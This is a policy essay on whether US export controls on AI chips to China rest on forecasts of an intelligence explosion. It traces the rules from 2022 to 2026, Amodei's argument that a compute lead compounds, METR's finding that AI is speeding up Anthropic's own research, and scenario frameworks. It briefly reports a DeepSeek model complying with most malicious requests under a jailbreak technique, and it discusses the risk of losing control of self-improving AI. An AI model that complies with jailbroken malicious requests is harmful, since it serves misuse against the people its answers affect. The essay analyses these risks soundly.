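# Do US chip export controls on China depend on expecting an intelligence explosion?

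## The rules since 2022 and the reasons officials gave for them

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before they ship the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, writes these chip controls and has rewritten them roughly once a year. Companion equipment controls restrict the machines that factories need to make such chips. President Biden's administration began the policy, and President Trump's has kept it, with large exceptions. In November 2026 the Trump administration extended it to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

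Chips matter here because they supply compute, the computing power that AI systems use for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Inference is running the finished model, and it takes more compute as more people or programs use the model.

Some defenders of the controls expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and progress accelerates sharply. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are called timelines. If timelines are short, meaning a few years, the country with more compute at that point might stay ahead permanently, and a lead of months would be worth almost any commercial sacrifice. Other defenders don't rely on this forecast and would deny China advanced chips for much the same reason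 that governments deny rivals jet engines. One way to judge whether the controls depend on the forecast is to look at what the people who wrote the rules said in public, and at what they have since said they were thinking.

### October 2022

Three weeks before the first rule, on 16 September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the doctrine behind it in a speech (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

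Sullivan's reasons were broader than AI, though people quote that line as if it were about AI. He called the chips "foundational", described computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers", and expected all of them to matter over the coming decade. He said that year's technology restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's army. AI appeared mainly as one item in a list of computing technologies, next to microelectronics and quantum systems, and the speech did not mention an intelligence explosion.

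Tarun Chhabra ran technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works for the AI company Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025, he said that the United States got into the habit of staying two generations ahead after the Soviet collapse, when no major rival was preparing to fight it. Cold War export controls had not given Moscow that leeway. On this account, the United States seeks the largest possible lead because of a judgement about China, and that reason would hold even if AI were a minor technology.

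The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, according to the summary in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence if its processing score (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, met both conditions. The second condition was especially relevant to training because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results.

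The equipment controls required a licence for tools sent to Chinese factories that made logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or finer, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Americans also needed a licence to support these factories.

In public BIS justified all this by military modernisation: weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, autonomous systems, and also surveillance and repression. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, remembers the case in much the same way. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said that officials talked about nuclear weapons and cryptologic modelling before they even got to very powerful AI. The controls, he said, "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most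 mental work.)

Chhabra, however, told ChinaTalk that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, and that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest things for people to understand. He added that the weapons uses were real, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the chips went directly to such work.

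That admission is awkward because a licence requirement on every advanced chip for every Chinese buyer was very broad if weapons modelling was the only concern. Some expectation about AI must also have shaped the policy, though officials mostly left it out of their public case. Both men were recalling a policy they had helped to write, well after ChatGPT's release, and Chhabra's employer campaigns for the controls, so their recollections are somewhat less reliable. But Chhabra's point about scale is more credible than the rest because it conflicts with the official explanation he had helped to give.

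### What the officials expected of AI

Buchanan traces his expectation to the scaling laws, particularly the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew, approximately in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-3 model, released a few months later, suggested that these seemingly modest reductions produced large gains in what a model could do. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that Washington should shift its concern from data to computing power. He and a few like-minded colleagues, including Chhabra, then joined the government and spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls adopted.

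This is a belief that compute drives AI progress, which people often confuse with expecting an intelligence explosion. A scaling law relates the inputs to training to the resulting model's performance. The relationship is the same whether humans or machines do the research, and taken alone it describes diminishing returns, since each further cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. An intelligence explosion also requires a feedback loop in which the output of AI systems speeds up AI progress. Someone could accept every published scaling result, find that loop implausible, and still want to keep the chips out of China.

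Expecting transformative AI soon doesn't require expecting an intelligence explosion, because AI could become transformative on a short schedule through steady improvement, with people still doing the research. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reported Buchanan's view that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive only after it left office. Six months later, Chhabra expected transformative capabilities within three years and spoke of odds of 60 or 70 per cent.

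Chhabra also told ChinaTalk that controls on commercial chips do collateral damage, and that how much of it to accept depends on the advantage one expects the technology to give: "If you think they could be transformative, then you take more risk". The case for some restriction came from the rivalry with China and from the likelihood that Chinese cloud companies would, in his view almost certainly, pass their AI on to the security services. Expectations about AI then determined how far the restrictions should go.

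The controls were weaker and came later than Buchanan wanted, which is some evidence that the government did not expect a decisive contest within a few years. Ordinary friction between agencies explains the delay nearly as well. One option in 2022 was to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, to cut China off from chipmaking equipment altogether. Buchanan wanted the most aggressive version, but the administration negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese instead. He also told ChinaTalk he wished the limits on memory chips had come earlier. Yet even Buchanan described a compute lead as something that "buys us time", and said he would never advise a nation to bank its whole future on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost all mental work.

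### From October 2023 to the Diffusion Rule

Nvidia responded to the first rule by making modified versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800. These were legal and good for training, with the same processing power as the originals but a data-transfer rate cut to below 600 gigabytes per second.

The October 2023 rule closed that gap. BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, which caught smaller chips that a buyer could combine to the same effect. Buchanan says he would have used that measure in 2022 if he could do it again. The rule kept the previous year's China-wide licensing, as the National Law Review noted, and extended licensing to more countries through which chips might travel and to companies headquartered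 in China, wherever they operated. BIS also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign companies. Foundries anywhere would need a licence to ship chips to them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A parallel rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the equipment controls.

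In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). A fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data, so a Chinese chipmaker that cannot get this memory has trouble building a competitive AI chip even if it can make the processor. The Bureau also added eight "red flags", warning signs that exporters have to look into before they ship, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

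The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week. Earlier chip controls had covered China and a limited set of other destinations, but this rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial. The remaining countries, well over a hundred including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, fell under national ceilings equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027, with more for companies that met security standards. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

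Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's official purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving places that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them. Of all the rules, this one looks most like the work of people who expected a major development in AI soon, because it limited where large-scale training could happen over three years and protected the models themselves. But a government worried only about smuggling through third countries would also have wanted much of it.

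Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments had protested, and the replacement stayed undefined for a long time afterwards.

### The H20 and the H200

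Nvidia made the H20 in response to the October 2023 rule. Its processing score is about 2,370, just below a 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is also below the related limit. Its limited processing power makes it weak for training, but it runs trained models well because inference depends heavily on memory, and the H20's memory is fast.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In mid-July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and officials also gave commercial reasons for keeping Chinese buyers on American chips. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give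 the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. It is hard to read a view about the pace of AI into these terms, because taking a share of the revenue does not reduce the risk the government cited in April.

The H200 was a much bigger concession, because its processing score is nearly seven times the H20's and it is a capable training chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the United States. The government arranged the payment separately, through a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the licensing terms. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score under 21,000 and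 memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Under the conditions, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers. The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order or use up foundry capacity needed for the American market. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. Chinese buyers had to screen their own remote users, and military end uses remained prohibited. The relaxation applied only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

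The stated aim of these conditions fits poorly with Sullivan's. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that they should ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. Staying ahead by some margin is close to the sliding scale Sullivan rejected in 2022. It is also hard to reconcile with a belief that a few months' lead in compute could be decisive, since a government that believed this would hardly let China buy one training chip for every two sold at home.

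### November 2026: remote access

Until late 2026, the controls largely did not cover Chinese companies renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. The case of Megaspeed prompted the government to change this. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) recounts that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The government's new rule came days later, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal.

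The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, which is a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

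The same rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS had said it would. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms may change. The rule had immediate effects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip analysts of that name, reports that Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries.

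The November rule uses the phrase "Super Intelligence" repeatedly, but this doesn't show what its drafters expect, because a footnote cites Executive Order 14434 as the reason for the wording. Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026 to "replace the term" artificial intelligence, in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes his explanation that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. That definition is wide enough to cover a shopping site's recommendation engine, which the November rule exempts.

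The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by citing more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Officials could have given many of these reasons in 2022, but their public case then relied on the use of chips in computers that simulate warheads. In 2026, BIS described advanced models themselves as the threat, and objected to foreign companies running them as well as training them. This is now the official argument, though Chhabra says it was the harder one to make in 2022. It assumes that AI models are already useful to armies and spies, or soon will be, and doesn't rely on the idea that they will speed up their own development.

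The timing had little to do with AI forecasts either. ABC News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and that Trump had suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security then took the unusual step of announcing, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

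## How an intelligence explosion would make a chip lead decisive

American officials have seldom argued in public that AI will speed up its own development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued this repeatedly, and in January 2025 he based a case for chip controls on it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's shares had fallen about 17 per cent. Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more, although a Chinese lab's success under them might suggest that they had failed.

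He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China also got them, both countries could build such AI, and the world would be "bipolar". Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least temporarily. Because AI can help to build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one.

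The argument is that export controls leave China with fewer chips, so its labs have less compute for research and automate AI research later. By then, American systems would already be improving their successors, so the US lead would grow. The United States would then turn that lead into a lasting strategic advantage.

Amodei hedged the last two steps. He wrote that there was "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage, and that it was unclear whether the unipolar world would last. He also had a second argument, which requires very powerful AI but neither those steps nor a feedback loop. He thought that even if China only matched the US in AI, it could put more of its talent and capital into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead.

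Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before he left in 2024, defended the controls that month on simpler grounds. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had used its chips more efficiently but would still have benefited from having many more, and that OpenAI's larger fleet let it move quickly from one reasoning model to the next. This argument depends little on his timelines, since more chips would also help a lab if AI progress were slower.

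### From fewer chips to a later start

The first step already holds in part. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The paper also includes an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened export controls. It also describes large leaks. In one case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

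Amodei's argument still holds if some chips are smuggled. He never thought the controls could stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, because a company can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. Legal sales are a bigger problem for his argument, because the January 2026 rule lets China buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, and smugglers would have trouble matching that.

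AI research needs compute because labs test ideas by training models, most of which outsiders never see. DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 training run at about $6 million, but it reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei points out that labs use the extra chips to develop the ideas behind a model. Once AI systems do the research themselves, a lab's inference compute also limits how many automated researchers it can run. This is the strongest step in the argument, and it explains why Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to become an advantage in algorithms.

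The usual objection is that scarcity makes engineers inventive, but Amodei's figures suggest that DeepSeek was following an existing trend in training costs. He agrees that its engineers produced real innovations. But he guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, and he estimates that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older.

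His fourfold figure also gives a rough idea of how late China would start. Suppose that both countries make the same efficiency gains at the same rate, that the United States has 11 times the compute, and that China's stock of chips stays fixed. China could then train today's best American model after log 11 / log 4 years, or about 21 months. It would get there sooner if its stock grew. This delay is within the range of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic gives for a possible American lead.

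If AI doubled the pace of these efficiency gains everywhere, costs would fall sixteenfold a year, and the same calculation would give a lead of about ten months. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead in calendar time, unless something keeps China from sharing in the speed-up.

Making Chinese labs start later depends on restricting their access to American models as well as to chips. Chinese labs use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic says they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. It also says they use American models as tools in their own AI research. A lab that can rent an automated researcher from an American company doesn't have to build one first. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap,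 but he also described Anthropic's decision to refuse service to companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. An American company could also keep its best model for internal research, so rivals couldn't distil it, though they could still try to steal it.

### What a month of lead is worth

How much a lead matters depends on how much research gets done during it. If progress is measured in months of work at the old, human-driven pace, the size of a lead is its length in calendar months multiplied by how many times faster research runs while it lasts. A rival that can copy each advance after three months limits that length to three months.

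| Pace of research during the lead | Value of a six-month lead | Value if the rival can copy after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months of progress | at most 3 |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | at most 6 |
| Ten times as fast | 60 months | at most 30 |

An intelligence explosion raises the value of each month that controls delay China, but that value falls if China can quickly copy US advances. Secrecy also becomes more valuable. If progress is ten times as fast as before, a leak that lets the rival copy an advance after two months instead of three shrinks the leader's lead by ten months of progress at the old pace.

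A large lead may not last long. If the US and China go through the same intelligence explosion six months apart, the gap between their systems is enormous while only the leader's progress is accelerating. The gap narrows once the leader's progress slows, whether because it runs out of chips or because the remaining problems are hard. The advantage lasts only if the leader's progress keeps accelerating or the leader does something while it is ahead that the follower can't undo.

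Anthropic offers cyber operations as an example. Its Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months clearly matters in that case. But defenders repair software, and a country with nuclear weapons still has them when its networks fail. In his 2025 essay, Amodei doesn't explain what the leader would do with its AI to make a temporary superiority permanent. Anthropic now warns that calling the competition a race can give "the false impression that there is a finish line".

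### Eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, who set the 2022 doctrine of keeping the largest possible lead, has since written about how far a government should bet on such a chain. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, begins with three uncertainties: whether AI will accelerate to superintelligence or improve more gradually, whether rivals will find breakthroughs hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or is content to follow and put its effort elsewhere. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and superintelligence is achievable in four of them.

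The five-step argument describes one of those four cases, in which breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing, and tight chip controls are most useful there. If copying is easy, the chips give the US a short head start, and the government would gain more from guarding model weights and stopping distillation. If China isn't racing, the controls are less urgent, and tightening them dramatically might persuade it to start. Someone who expects superintelligence therefore still has to judge whether breakthroughs are hard to copy and whether China is racing.

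Sullivan and Feldman complain that people usually leave such assumptions unstated. Those who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman want a strategy that protects the American advantage in several possible futures and changes as evidence comes in. For export controls, that favours measures a government can tighten later over a policy that relies on an explosion happening. But chip sales can't be reversed, so a government that waits for proof of an explosion may find that the compute is already in China.

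### Is AI already accelerating AI research?

The evidence for acceleration is much better than it was when Amodei wrote in 2025. Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

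The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

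*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

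At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month lead is worth a little over 11 months of progress. At 1.4 times, it is worth a little over eight. Both figures make the lead more valuable than before, but they fall far short of the 60 months that would make it look decisive. An explosion requires the multiplier to keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the trend the same way in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next.) *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that experts at a workshop before METR's study disagreed about whether automated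 research would lead to rapid acceleration at all, and that some saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In its securities filing of early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress.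 It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. Anthropic knows more than anyone outside the company, but it was also about to sell shares.

METR's study also covers one well-supplied American company. It doesn't measure how much Chinese labs have sped up, with or without help from American models, and the compounding lead depends on the difference between the American and Chinese speedups.

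### Whether a race is the right response

Someone who accepts the whole forecast can still reject the controls. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, makes this case in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He traces the controls partly to "compute governance", steering AI by controlling access to chips, and objects to the zero-sum view that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. He argues that a race on those terms raises the risk of conflict over Taiwan and blocks agreements on safety.

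The defenders' own premises imply a danger over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and which China claims as its territory. If Chinese leaders believed that those chips would give the United States permanent military superiority within a year or two, they might decide that waiting was riskier than a blockade. They would have no such reason to hurry if they expected AI to progress gradually. So this objection also depends on a forecast of AI progress, in this case by Chinese leaders, and there is little public evidence of what they expect.

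Others think a nearby explosion calls for a joint slowdown, because getting there first is no advantage if nobody can yet control systems that improve themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with American regulation and then extending it to an international agreement. The group argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on.

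Amodei has moved part of the way towards this view. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. By September he was writing that self-improvement had begun and that companies had to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI systems safer. In the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America sought "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and the Chinese commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

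In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and urged the United States to work with China on safety while maintaining export controls. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he said in December that he would back a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted such a deal would last and listed chip controls among the measures that could slow AI worldwide.

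In 2025 Amodei hoped the US lead might compound, but now he mostly wants it as time to work on safety. The United States can't use the same months both to extend its lead and to slow down for safety. It would lose all of a 12-month lead by stopping for a year, and a two-year slowdown would use up even the longest lead in Anthropic's range. Export controls give it more time because they also slow China.

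Defenders add that a near-tie would be worse. With Chinese labs close behind, Anthropic argues, companies would rush out models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8 per cent for American reference models. The jailbreaking figures measure misuse, though, and are little evidence of whether a lab could keep control of a system that improves itself. A lead over China also doesn't make anyone use it for safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google race each other too, and chip controls do nothing about that. Amodei accepts the point, since his plan includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, and he says some of that coordination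 would need government support.

The record so far is mixed on whether controls block agreements with China. Around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. The controls were in force at the time, so they don't rule out all cooperation. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give up compute, while a verified freeze would probably need inspectors in data centres. The United States had also begun to allow H200 sales by then, so the hotline is a poor guide to what Beijing would agree to under the stricter controls Amodei wants.

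## What a chip advantage is worth without an intelligence explosion, and how long it lasts

Chinese labs have built models close to the best American ones despite the chip controls. Lennart Heim, an information scientist then at the American research organisation RAND, thinks the controls should not be judged by whether they keep China from building good models. In April 2025 he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but argued that the United States would still keep a large advantage because it had far more chips. His argument, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), starts from how companies use compute.

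Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with far fewer chips can therefore devote enough of them to one project to produce a competitive model. Heim compares this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product, but not in large quantities or cheaply. The shortage limits everything else labs do with chips, mainly serving users and running experiments. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, he gave the example of a company that can support 1 million users instead of 10 million. It then earns less and collects less data, so it has less money to buy chips for its next model.

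The same goes for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and both countries have equally good models and give the same share of their compute to running agents, the United States can run about ten times as many. That ratio is the same whether each agent is as good as a trainee or an expert. Heim calls these agents virtual employees and expects them to work in drug discovery, logistics and AI research, among other things.

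Ten times as many agents won't do ten times as much useful work, because companies give the first ones the most valuable jobs. If output grew with the square root of the number of agents, ten times as many would produce about 3.2 times as much. The tenfold figure is also generous, since the chart in Heim's article shows the United States with 77 per cent of compute and China with 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six.

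None of these steps requires a short timeline or AI that speeds up its own development. But AI has to be useful enough that companies would run more of it if they had the chips, and in 2024 it was unclear whether that was true in China. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, pointed out in the same interview that renting AI chips reportedly cost less there than in the United States, which would be odd in a shortage. By May 2026, there was evidence of a shortage. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a ten-day trip to several leading Chinese AI companies, reported that a lack of compute was holding them back.

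The first step of Heim's argument may also weaken, which would favour the controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, finds that much of the world's AI compute is still held outside the top labs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. If frontier projects come to need most of a country's chips, China won't be able to match them by concentrating the chips it has.

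### Reasoning, cyber operations and rented chips

Reasoning models make the total stock of chips matter more because they improve their answers by generating more text before they reply. In Heim's example, a question that used to occupy the chips for one second now occupies them for ten, so the same data centre can answer a tenth as many questions. The controls on high-bandwidth memory probably hurt inference in particular, since it relies on that memory.

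Military uses fit the argument less well. Heim told ChinaTalk that a task that once took 500 hours of chip time might later take 100, so any particular capability gets easier to obtain. Chip controls therefore can't keep it out of China indefinitely. Some military applications, such as recognising tanks in photographs, need little compute to begin with, and Heim thought China might already lead in computer vision.

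Cyber operations are somewhere in between. Anthropic's Mythos models showed how much one model can do. In a report on competition with China, JPMorganChase warned that such capabilities could widen asymmetries between countries overnight, and assumed that China would develop comparable technology. Later in 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos 5 at identifying software vulnerabilities, according to Noahpinion. If both countries have such models, the one with more compute can search more code and repair more of its own. That helps a defender with millions of programs to check, though an attacker may need to find only one flaw.

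Selling computing time also gives the United States leverage that selling chips doesn't, because a buyer keeps the chip, while a cloud company can check who its customers are and cut them off. Heim proposed using American cloud companies as gatekeepers for this reason. This works only if someone checks the customers, and before the remote-access rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could mostly rent whatever computing time they wanted.

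### The worlds without superintelligence

Four of the eight worlds that Sullivan and Feldman describe have no superintelligence. AI in these worlds is "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress runs into limits, at least for a while, and systems that excel at mathematics or coding may still have poor judgement. Their advice on controls in these worlds depends on how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough and on whether China is racing for the frontier.

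| Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Keep export controls to slow China, without hindering the spread of American systems abroad |
| Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and spread the benefits, and keep critical parts of the technology at home |
| Easy | Racing | Put diffusion first; controls bring less benefit and might in extreme cases get in the way |
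| Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default, as in the contest over 5G |

So Sullivan and Feldman would keep the controls without an intelligence explosion, but clearly only where catching up is hard. Heim's argument is a reason to think they give up on controls too readily in the third case. Copying a model doesn't supply the chips to run it, and Sullivan and Feldman note that software may be easy to reproduce while hardware is not. Even if China copied every American model within weeks, it would still run fewer agents than the US until it could make or buy enough chips. If AI progress is gradual, the case for controls depends more on how long that takes than on how good the latest Chinese model is.

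### Too late or too early?

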